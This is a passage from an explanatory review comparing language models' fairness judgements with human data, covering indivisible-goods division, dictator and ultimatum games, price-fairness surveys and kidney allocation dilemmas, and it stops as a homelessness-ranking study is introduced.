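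Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Models accepted fewer divisions when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable", and fewer again when it referred to the whole "allocation" instead of "your share". Anyone who uses a model as a proxy therefore chooses a fairness standard when writing the question, perhaps without noticing.

The story around the question usually made less difference. When Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors and refugees, the pattern mostly stayed the same. Large exceptions included Phi-4, which accepted every proportional share as a pirate but only 27% as a refugee receiving disaster supplies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became more willing to accept small shares. When a persona prompt described Gemini 2.5 Pro as generous, its acceptance of maximin shares in the own-share version rose from zero to 35%, and its acceptance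 of the largest bundles fell from 100% to 37%. A generous person might plausibly reject half of the treasure as too much. But the human participants answered only as pirates, so we can't tell whether people would have shifted in the same direction. Training two models on the human answers didn't solve the problem either, as a later section explains.

### What students and models proposed for others

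Planning a division is a different task, because the planner has to find a good division before judging it. The human benchmark is a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe gave to 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn in 2001, reported in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007). It had ten problems, each with two or three people and three to six items, and some also included a little money. The students acted as impartial arbiters in eight of the problems and could throw items away in all ten.

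Many students gave up value for the sake of equality or to avoid envy. In the first problem, 70% discarded an item worth 5 to each person, which left the two people with 49 and 48. Only 23% chose to give it to the person with 48, for a result of 49 and 53. The sixth problem tests equality more severely. The three people, I, II and III, value four items as follows:

| | Value to I | Value to II | Value to III |
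|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 48 | 25 | 2 |
| Item B | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Item C | 3 | 40 | 45 |
| Item D | 45 | 15 | 52 |

If person I gets D, person II gets A and B, and person III gets C, each has exactly 45. All three would be better off if person I got A, person II got B and C, and person III got D, but the students chose the equal division most often.

Hosseini and Khanna gave these problems to four models from 2024, with 100 runs per problem. The next table compares the students' choices in the sixth problem with each model's most common answer.

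| Value to I, II, III | Feature | Students | Most common answer of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | equal | 33% | no model |
| 48, 60, 52 | envy-free, best for the worst-off | 28% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40, 52 | envy-free, one item discarded | 18% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | highest total | 8% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. Someone seeking advice might well prefer Claude's usual answer, since it leaves everyone better off. But as a proxy for these students, it would miss the view that a third of them held.

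Across the questionnaire, divisions that minimized inequality made up 31% of the students' proposals and between 6.5 and 8.5% of each model's, and the models proposed them only where they were also envy-free or had some other merit. In one problem, which included 5 units of money, one way to share the items gave the three people 45, 40 and 45. Giving the second person all the money made the three equal, and 55% of the students did that. GPT-4o did it in 8% of runs, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never did.

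The gap was smaller for envy-freeness. Claude proposed envy-free divisions in 51% of its answers, compared with 44% for the students and 41% for GPT-4o. Like the students, the models were often willing to discard a minor item to avoid envy. The questionnaire usually allowed several envy-free divisions but only one equal division, which made an envy-free answer easier to reach, so the students' answers don't show that they cared more about envy than about equality. In separate bargaining experiments, reported in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe found that comparisons between people's payoffs played the dominant role.

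The students and models also seem to have used different procedures. The students mostly explained their choices as giving each person the item that person valued most. The models' explanations described handing out the items one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly. The models' method tends to raise total welfare but can leave one person with most of the goods.

The students did not all agree, and they are a narrow group to represent human preferences. In the second problem, an equal division and an envy-free one tied for first place. Among the students who picked one of those two, 68% of law students and 46% of economics students chose the envy-free division.

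### Menus, personas and places at the table

A model might fail to propose an equal division because it doesn't favour equality, or because it can't find one. In the sixth problem, there are 256 ways to give out or discard the four items, and only a few of them make everyone equal. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short menu of answers for five problems, one of them new, so that the models didn't have to search. The menus were mostly made up of the students' most popular answers.

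When the models chose from a menu instead of proposing their own divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total. The menu greatly changed the answers of two of the four models, so their proposals were poor evidence of what they would select.

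Hosseini and Khanna interpret this as closer alignment with human values, but GPT-4o and Claude seem to have favoured equality more than the students did. In the fifth problem, only 9% of the students proposed the equal division, while half preferred one that gave 52, 48 and 51. Both models picked the equal division from a menu more than 80% of the time. The comparison is uneven, though, because the students never saw a menu. Perhaps more of them would have chosen the equal division if someone had pointed it out.

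The persona tests support the idea that difficulty finding suitable divisions was part of the problem. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models personas that cared about a particular criterion, or directly instructed them to satisfy it. With a persona that cared about equality, GPT-4o found a perfectly equal division in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse. With a persona that cared about total welfare, Claude succeeded almost every time. Total welfare is easy to maximize because each item just goes to whoever values it most. A model that fails to act on an egalitarian persona may therefore be unable to find an equal division, rather than disinclined to choose one.

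When the prompt asked for "the most desirable" allocation or just "an allocation", the models reverted to maximizing total welfare. The word "fair" changed their answers, but not enough to match the students'.

Making the planner one of the recipients had no clear effect on the students' proposals. It changed the models' proposals, but in no consistent direction. In the second problem, GPT-4o and Claude both usually gave the third person 43 when they were outsiders. When the prompt put them in that person's place, GPT-4o usually gave itself 52 and Claude usually gave itself 23.

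Irrelevant details also affected the models' answers. Asking for the answer in a fixed format changed the most common division in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave the same answer to the fifth problem in 99 of 100 runs, but in only 7 after the researchers listed the items in a different order. Such a result is very weak evidence of anyone's idea of fairness, and it shows that a model can be almost perfectly consistent over repeated runs and still be unreliable.

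### Bigger problems and real disputes

Ten hand-made problems may not represent fair division in general. Cookson and colleagues generated random problems with up to ten people and up to five times as many items as people, and added 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results of both planner studies are for models from 2024.

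Cookson and colleagues scored each division by how nearly it satisfied EF1. For each person, they divided the value of that person's own bundle by the value of another person's bundle without its best item, using the first person's valuations throughout. The score is the lowest such ratio between any two people, capped at 1. A score of 0.35 means that someone values their own bundle only 35% as much as another person's bundle without its best item. They also measured each division's total welfare as a percentage of the highest possible.

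When asked for a fair division, the models gave up a lot of fairness, by this measure, for slightly more total welfare.

| | Average EF1 score | Share of highest total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 1.00 | 86% |

The last row shows a standard algorithm that picks the division with the largest product of the values people place on their own shares. It always satisfies EF1, because the product falls sharply when anyone gets very little.

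The conflict was sharpest when some people reported much larger values than others. Giving those people nearly everything then maximizes total welfare, and the models tended towards this. On Spliddit, everyone's values add up to 1,000, so nobody can gain an advantage by reporting larger values overall. The models came closer to EF1 in these real cases, but the common scale can't be the only reason, because they also did better there than on random problems with equal totals. The real cases were mostly small. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah's *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft of the study, reports that 68% involved three people and 63% involved six items.

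Cookson and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards EF1 with two prompts. The first defined EF1 as a fairness criterion and asked for a division that met it. This helped, but the scores still fell as the conflict with total welfare grew. The second posed the same task as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or people receiving goods. With this prompt, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores held steady, while Claude's divisions still favoured total welfare. The researchers conclude that the word "fair" brings in the model's own prior notions, which compete with the stated goal. The earlier draft, which used different random problems and had no puzzle version, had found that naming a criterion barely changed the results. The advice to state a mathematical objective therefore rests on one prompt, which worked for two of the three models.

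No people answered these questions, so the study can't show whether favouring total welfare makes a model a bad proxy. It seems likely, since only 12% of the Bonn students' proposals had the highest total welfare, but the students were solving much smaller problems. A person facing five recipients and 15 items might also hand out the items one by one without checking the overall result.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about envy

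The results on envy-freeness look contradictory. In Han and colleagues' study, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, but in Cookson and colleagues' study, the models' divisions produced a great deal of envy. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The judge's role probably matters most. In an envy-free division, each recipient already holds the bundle they value most, so even a purely selfish recipient would accept it. High acceptance rates therefore don't show that the models object to envy among other people. Unlike the pirates, planners have to consider everybody's envy at once and weigh it against total welfare.

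The size of the problem also matters. A pirate can check for envy by comparing one number in the prompt with three others. With five people and 15 items there are about 30 billion possible divisions, and Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Giving each item to the person who values it most takes a single pass through the list, whereas avoiding envy requires keeping track of every bundle. Some of the models' apparent preference for total welfare may therefore arise because it is easier to calculate. When there were exactly as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone one item, even when this lowered the total. Planners in the Bonn problems could also avoid envy easily by throwing items away, but Cookson and colleagues required the models to hand out everything.

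The models also differ in age. Han and colleagues included models from 2025 and 2026, and models have become much better at mathematics since 2024. A current model would probably find the equal divisions that GPT-4o missed, but it might not propose them. Cookson and colleagues expect habits shared by all three of their models to persist, arguing that developers train on largely the same text. These studies can't show whether that will happen. Nor can they show how much of the disagreement comes from each difference, because role, size and model all changed together.

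### What a list of values leaves out

All of these problems represent a person's claim only by a number. Suppose one sister values a piano at 45 because she plays it every day, and another values it at 45 because she could sell it. Their claims count as equal in the questionnaire, but many people wouldn't consider them equal. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, in which people's choices depended on whether a recipient's valuation came from needs, tastes or beliefs. The pirate task omits this information, so it measures agreement only when respondents don't know the reasons for the valuations.

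The pirate scenario also leaves out merit. Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, asked students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia who should receive a single indivisible good. The Belgians leaned most towards equal resources, the Burkinabè students gave a large weight to innate capacities, and the Indonesians focused on what people had produced. A model could match the answers in the pirate scenario perfectly and still have no way to predict these differences, because the scenario includes neither abilities nor production.

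The valuations are also tidier than those a real family would give. Heirs may not know what a ring is worth to them, or may exaggerate to get it. In these studies a bundle is always worth the sum of its parts, but one candlestick from a pair may be worth much less than half the pair. People also care how a decision is made. Hosseini and colleagues describe research in which users of Spliddit-style methods found divisions fairer when they reached them by discussion than when an algorithm calculated them.

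When Cookson and colleagues told the models in a sentence that the items were heirlooms and the recipients were siblings whose parent had died, the divisions barely changed. They suggest that a longer account might matter, for instance if it described a history of rivalry, but their prompts gave the siblings no history.

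## Economic games and judgements about fair prices

In fair-division questionnaires, people mostly judge what is fair, whereas in economic games a player can treat someone else well only by giving up money. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides alone how much to give to a second player. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing, so any gift reflects generosity or a wish to follow a social norm. In the *ultimatum game*, which Henrich and colleagues used in small-scale societies, the second player can also refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusals are easier to interpret than offers, because fear of refusal affects the offers. A person who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to punish an unfair split.

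On average, people give away about 28% of the money in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders refuse about 16% of offers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes these averages from analyses that pool many experiments.

Economists often explain behaviour in both games with a formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player's satisfaction is their own payoff, minus α for every dollar by which the other player is ahead, or minus β for every dollar by which the other player is behind. According to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), typical human estimates are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Suppose a proposer offers a share *s* of the money, up to one half. Accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to the responder and refusing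 is worth 0, so the responder accepts any share of at least α/(1 + 2α). That is 27% if α is 0.6 and 33% if α is 1. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) describes people often refusing offers below about 30%, which fits this range.

A dictator who gives a share *s* gets utility (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*). If β is below one half, utility falls with every dollar given, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is above one half, the dictator gives half. Under this formula nobody gives 28%, so the human average of 28% would have to come from a mixture, such as 56% of people giving half and 44% giving nothing. Real people also give amounts in between, but a model that gave 28% every time could match the human average and still resemble very few people.

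### The price of snow shovels

Horton and colleagues call a simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. They give a model preferences and information, put it in a situation and observe what it chooses. One of their tests uses a survey question that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1986, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) reports that 82% of 107 Canadian respondents considered this unfair.

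Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question with six political personas and four new prices: 16, 20, 40 and 100 dollars. They collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price, on a scale from 1 ("very unfair") to 4 ("completely fair"). The table shows the average rating over the four prices, calculated from their regression results.

| Persona | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Socialist | 1.2 |
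| Leftist | 1.3 |
| Liberal | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 2.7 |
| Conservative | 3.0 |
| Libertarian | 3.5 |

The political label accounted for about 80% of the variation in the ratings, and the size of the price increase for only about 4%. According to the fitted line, charging 100 dollars instead of 16 lowered the rating by half a point, while replacing a libertarian with a socialist lowered it by 2.3 points. Answers also varied little within each persona. For about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were the same.

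Horton and colleagues ran GPT-4 only with political personas, so there is no single GPT-4 figure to compare with the human 82%. The left-leaning personas always judged the 20-dollar price unfair or very unfair, while the other three had averages much closer to "acceptable". A simulated sample would therefore have to be roughly four-fifths left-leaning to reach 82%. Horton and colleagues think the human respondents may have leaned left, since they lived in Toronto and Vancouver, but the respondents' politics are unknown. Changing the mix of personas can produce almost any percentage, so the model agrees with people here at most on the direction of the judgement.

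The shovel question is famous, so GPT-4 may have memorized it. To check this, Horton and colleagues translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variations, such as a bakery that raises its prices before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" versions meant to draw different answers. The ratings kept their left-to-right political order in both sets of rewritten questions, so the pattern doesn't depend on the shovel example. The pattern was weaker in translation, where simulated conservatives and moderates gave almost the same ratings. No people answered the new versions, so these checks can't establish whether GPT-4's answers were accurate.

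Varying the reason for the price would be more informative. Kahneman and his colleagues found that the reason greatly affected people's judgements of fairness. When a grocer raised the price of lettuce after costs had gone up, 79% of 101 respondents found the increase acceptable. When a table maker left its price unchanged although its profit margin had grown, only 47% found this unfair. A model that matches people's judgements of fair prices should reproduce these differences without being given a political label.

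### Choosing between two payoffs

Horton and colleagues also used dictator games from Charness and Rabin (2002), in which the dictator chooses between two fixed outcomes. In one game, the dictator can take 600 and leave 400 for the other player, or take 300 and leave 700. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model) played six such games 100 times each.

Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people. Llama tended to make selfish choices, while the other three models favoured the larger total payoff, much as models did in the fair-division problems. Charness and Rabin's results are almost certainly in the training data of all four models, so training on an experiment's results does not ensure that a model reproduces them.

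The models nearly always followed instructions to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. People were more divided. In one game, 52% of them chose 400 for each player over an option with a larger total, while GPT-4o chose the larger total every time when told to care only about the total.

Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the three personas that best matched the human percentages in the six games. They tested it on two-stage games, in which the first player either settles the outcome or leaves the choice to the second. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixture, which means the typical error in the share of players choosing an option fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31. That is still a large error for anyone who wants to know what a population would choose.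 A later section discusses prompts that researchers have optimized on the same data.

For three of the four models, the best mixture contained no fairness personas, and for GPT-4o it contained 10%. Many of the human players may still have cared about equality. Taking 600 and leaving 400 pays the dictator more than the alternative does and also leaves a smaller gap between the players, so the choice fits both selfishness and a concern for equality. A mixture can therefore reproduce people's choices while misrepresenting their motives, and it would predict choices wrongly in a game where the two motives conflict.

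### How much models give away

Newer tests let the model name any amount. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models divide a sum between themselves and another participant. They worded the request in ten neutral ways and repeated each ten times. Most of the models typically split the money equally, whereas people give away 28% on average. When these models split it unequally, they tended to give even more, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and more often favoured itself.

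The researchers also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request:

- Short system prompts, such as one describing the model as a helpful assistant, made little difference except to Mixtral.
- The longer system prompts that DeepSeek and xAI use for their own chatbots made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous.
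- Gemini gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller one.
- Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split in nearly every version. This makes them more predictable but not more like people, who vary in how much they give.

Bin Tareaf tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and none reliably came within five percentage points of the 28% that humans gave. All 12 were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested were also small or a generation old by 2025, so neither study shows how the strongest current models would play.

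A more basic problem is that the money isn't real, and a model would have no use for it anyway. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the model must divide 100 dollars and answer with only a whole number. A person who gives away 5 dollars has 5 dollars less to spend, and reluctance to lose that money is a large part of what the game measures. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models split equally because they have no self-interest, because of how developers trained them, or because an equal split is a safe answer. Any of these explanations would make a model's gift poor evidence of what people do with their own money.

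### Offers, refusals and a misleading average

In the ultimatum game, seven of the 12 models offered about half of the money on average, three offered about a fifth, and Qwen2.5-7B offered 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 40%. But the mean over all 12 models is 42.5%, so a researcher who pooled them would report a close match with people.

Even Qwen2.5-14B probably matched only the average. Its mean offer was almost the same in each run of 50 games, which suggests it offered about 40 of 100 points nearly every time.

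Bin Tareaf used refusals to test whether models respond to the payoffs or repeat a familiar pattern. Each model saw a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, first under the usual rules and then under new rules that gave a responder 40 points for refusing. Under the new rules, a responder maximising its points should refuse any offer below 40, while one repeating the human habit of refusing less than about a third of the total would still accept 33 or 37.

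Only a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model in the group trained to reason at length, set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Qwen3-32B set its minimum at about 30, as people usually do, and lost points by accepting 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen2.5-14B, whose offers matched the human average, became more willing to accept low offers once refusing earned more points. This test measures how well the models follow the incentive rather than how closely they match people, but it shows that a model can match the human average in a famous game and still respond perversely when the rules change.

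Horton and colleagues defend memorization by comparing models to students of game theory. A poor student memorizes the answer to one game, while a good student memorizes the concept and can apply it to new games. Memorization is therefore a problem only if it is shallow. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that it often is in small models, and testing a model on the original game alone can't show whether it has memorized the answer or the concept.

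### Are models more equal-handed than people?

Teo reviews 15 studies of how models and people play strategic games, and concludes that the models were strikingly consistent in being fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But these are different tendencies, and they conflict in the ultimatum game. The textbook solution there is to offer next to nothing, because a responder who cares only about money will accept it, whereas the fair offer is an equal split.

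The individual entries support a narrower conclusion. Of the seven studies of bargaining games, two clearly found models more generous or fairer than people, and two found roughly human patterns. In a fifth, by Kitadai and colleagues, better reasoning moved the results away from human behaviour and towards the textbook solution. In a sixth, GPT-3.5 resembled people while GPT-4 was more coldly rational. The seventh compared two ways of setting up a simulation. Two of the 15 studies had no human comparison, and Teo, who worked largely from abstracts, could seldom establish how big the differences were. One exception is Brookins and DeBacker's 2023 study of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

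Teo proposes that people depart from the textbook solution because they can't compute it fully, whereas a model retrieves it from its training text. This fits the finding about reasoning but is hard to reconcile with the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to keep everything, but most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested gave half.

Equality is also only one part of fairness. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) found that GPT-4 cared more about equal outcomes than people did, but was less inclined to reward someone for cooperating. It retaliated strongly against behaviour it treated as harmful. A proxy like this might predict support for equal shares well but underestimate how much people want to repay a favour.

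More reasoning may weaken the tendency towards equality, though the evidence is indirect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reasoned before answering came closer to maximizing their expected gains, mainly in choices between gambles. When they induced sadness in a small Qwen3 model, it refused unfair offers more often and gave more in the dictator game, and human studies have found both effects. But in the gambling tasks, prompts that described an emotion often produced extreme reactions, such as a frightened persona that never took a bet, so a change in the right direction can still be much too large.

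### What people expect of a model that divides their money

These comparisons treat human behaviour as the target. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked whether people want a model acting for someone to behave as a person would. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half rated them as choices made by a human dictator, and half as choices made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Ratings ran from −1, "very socially inappropriate", to 1, "very socially appropriate". Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe the social norm is rather than their private opinions.

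Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But people judged eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when a model made them, including every division that left the dictator with more than the recipient. The largest drop, 0.21, was for giving 4 pounds. Ratings for giving 8 pounds or more did not differ significantly. These effects are modest, because neighbouring answers on the scale are 0.67 apart. The rating of the equal split also fell by 0.20, which suggests that part of the effect is discomfort with delegating the decision at all rather than a demand for more generosity.

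In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They considered it just as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. When the offer came from a model rather than a person, participants found refusal more appropriate by 0.12 to 0.17 for offers of 6 or more out of 10, but no more appropriate for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people object to a model that is too generous with the money of the person it represents.

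The models' equal splits poorly imitate human dictators, who give 28% on average, but they match what people say a dictator should do. A model may therefore be a better guide to the norm than to behaviour, at least in Britain and for this simple game. It would still not represent the people who consider a different division more appropriate.

Which of the two a model should match depends on its use. A charity that wants to forecast donations needs a model that reproduces people's reluctance to part with money. But a model that divides money for its user would be less acceptable if it copied the average human dictator. It would give away about 3 pounds out of 10, and people rated that choice 0.18 lower when a model made it than when a person did.

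## Realistic allocation cases: organs, housing help and robots

Fair-division questionnaires describe a recipient by little more than a list of values. A patient who needs a kidney also has an age, a medical history and perhaps children, and people disagree about which of these facts should count. The closest comparisons between people and models on such decisions concern who gets a donated kidney and which homeless households get housing. Claure, Moosa and Vázquez (2025) have studied how to infer people's fairness judgements of robots in everyday settings.

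### What counts when two patients need one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and early 2025 cases that earlier researchers had put to people. In each case, two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year.

The patients in the first 14 cases differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependent children. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched the majority less well on children. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer children. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, as people did, but departed from the human majority when age or drinking also differed. The models also disagreed with one another. In one case, a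 childless 18-year-old competed with a 32-year-old who had two children, and neither drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of runs.

A second set of cases shows how much each feature mattered. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other health problem or a skin cancer in remission. These features give eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people had judged in an earlier study. Everyone put young light drinkers at the top and old heavy drinkers at the bottom. The table shows the percentage of contests won by each of the four kinds of patient in between.

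| Patient | People's ranking | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 3rd | 57 | 43 | 68 | 60 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 4th | 72 | 68 | 47 | 58 |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 5th | 29 | 34 | 54 | 42 |
| Old, light drinker, cancer | 6th | 43 | 51 | 31 | 41 |

These rankings can be modelled by giving each advantage a weight (*a* for being young, *d* for drinking little and *h* for having no other illness) and preferring the patient with the larger total. People put the young heavy drinker above the old light drinker when both were healthy, so *a* > *d*. They also put a healthy old light drinker above a young heavy drinker with cancer, so *d* + *h* > *a*. Age therefore counted most, but the other two advantages together could outweigh it. For DeepSeek V3, *a* > *d* + *h*, so they could not together make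 up for being old. For Llama, *d* > *a* + *h*, so youth and having no other illness could not make up for heavy drinking. GPT-4o's ranking allowed trade-offs but gave drinking more weight than age.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the human order exactly, though by narrow margins. Neither matched it when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, was lowered from 1 to 0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to ranking age above drinking when each question was asked in a fresh conversation. The weights therefore depend partly on how the questions are asked.

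### Contested cases and people who change their minds

Boerstler and colleagues designed another group of cases in 2024 to test whether people's moral preferences stay stable. In the easy cases, one patient was better off on every feature, and more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, as did the models. In the controversial cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time already spent on the waiting list. They also tended not to treat having children or drinking moderately as making up for a record of serious crimes.

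Dickerson and colleagues describe people's preferences in these contested cases as unstable. Some disagreement between a person and a model is therefore unavoidable, since the same person might have answered differently in another session. A later section discusses the general limit this places on what a model can achieve. But instability doesn't explain why most models choose the less popular patient, because people who waver push the overall result towards an even split.

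The models also showed far less disagreement. In the first 14 cases, people chose against the majority in 17% of their answers. Eight models, each run 60 times, went against their own usual choice in only 0.2 to 6% of answers.

### Undecided, or in favour of a lottery

A person who finds two claims equally strong may not want to choose between them. When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first 14 cases with the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly all of them, but models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

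A newer study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found almost the reverse. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The cases also involve two patients and one kidney, but the patients are identical except that patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. B has stopped, and the doctor expects B to do as well after the transplant as patient A. The respondent can choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

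About 68% of people gave the kidney to A, 3% gave it to B and 29% decided randomly. The models decided randomly 83% of the time, yet they held B as responsible for the behaviour as people did, as the next table shows. The first two rows come from a companion set of cases in which B had either stopped the behaviour or continued it. Those cases also included "unhealthy eating" as a fourth kind of behaviour.

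| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B is responsible for the organ failure (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Deciding on the basis of B's behaviour is unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Missing out is B's own fault (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The gap in the title is this difference between holding B responsible and letting that responsibility affect who gets the kidney. There is no consensus that past behaviour should count in such decisions, so the models' position may well be defensible. But a model that always decided randomly would match 29% of the people surveyed, while one that always chose A would match 68%.

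Hosseini and colleagues argue that models avoided the coin in the earlier study because its patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age and health, which gave a model grounds for choosing. The wording of the random option doesn't explain why models chose the coin in the newer study. When the researchers relabelled that option for five models, 79% of answers chose "decide randomly" and 74% chose "flip a coin". Drinking appears in both studies. In the earlier one, it could be a sign that a transplant was less likely to last. In the newer one, the doctor's statement rules that out, so the only remaining reason to pass over B is that B deserves it less. Models seem to accept a worse medical outlook as a reason to pass over a patient, but not the judgement that the patient is less deserving.

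A test with hip replacements gives this reading some support. Smoking makes wounds heal badly after hip surgery, which is a practical reason to prefer a non-smoker. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, always decided randomly about kidneys and lung cancer treatment but chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip cases. But most other models' choices changed little. Also, only Llama 3.3 70B was in both kidney studies, so part of the change between them may come from newer training.

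Someone can choose a lottery because they are undecided, or because they are quite sure that two patients have equal claims and that only chance can settle the matter fairly. When the third option was labelled "decline to choose", the models' selection of it fell to 59%, which suggests that many of their random choices expressed a view about fairness rather than hesitation. A coin-flip option can't separate these two motives in people either. Researchers who want to measure indecision need to offer "I can't decide" and "they should draw lots" as separate answers.

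The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In 279 answers, a model rated B as highly responsible but still decided randomly, and in 97% of these the reasoning both acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The study labelled the reasoning by keyword search, so the exact percentage may be imprecise. In this part of the study, the lighter models decided randomly in 72% of cases and the most capable ones in 98%. As with the fair-division problems, the more capable models' answers were further from the human answers.

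The size of the gap depends on the procedure. Most results come from long conversations in which a model answered about many patients in turn. When each question was asked separately, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, which is still more than twice the human share.

What B could have known also affected the models' ratings much more than people's. When B had no easy way to learn that the behaviour was dangerous, the models' rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 on the seven-point scale. People's average ratings varied by only 0.4 across the same conditions. A model used as a proxy would predict that a public health campaign changes how much the public blames patients, but the survey found almost no such effect.

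### Training models on people's kidney choices

Further training on human decisions might correct a model that weighs the features wrongly. Dickerson and colleagues used the choices of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four open models on everyone's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct. A decision tree, a short flowchart that a computer fits to the data, reached 78% without a language model.

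With the coin flip included, Qwen-3-14B improved from 45% to 66%. The trained models now flipped coins fairly often, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

These models received information only about the two patients, not about who was deciding. In a separate test, eight larger models received 20 of a person's choices in the prompt and had to predict that person's other 20. Four did better than they had without the examples and four did worse, and none got more than about 64% right. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices got 82% right, so the examples evidently contained enough information to predict the individual's choices, but the language models made little use of it.

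### Who gets housing first

The patients in kidney dilemmas are invented, but public agencies already rank real people for scarce help. Many American communities have ranked homeless households with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores them on health, housing history and other risks. Caseworkers see the score but can use their own judgement. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) obtained the questionnaire answers of 1,584 households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024 and had two models rank the households by need.

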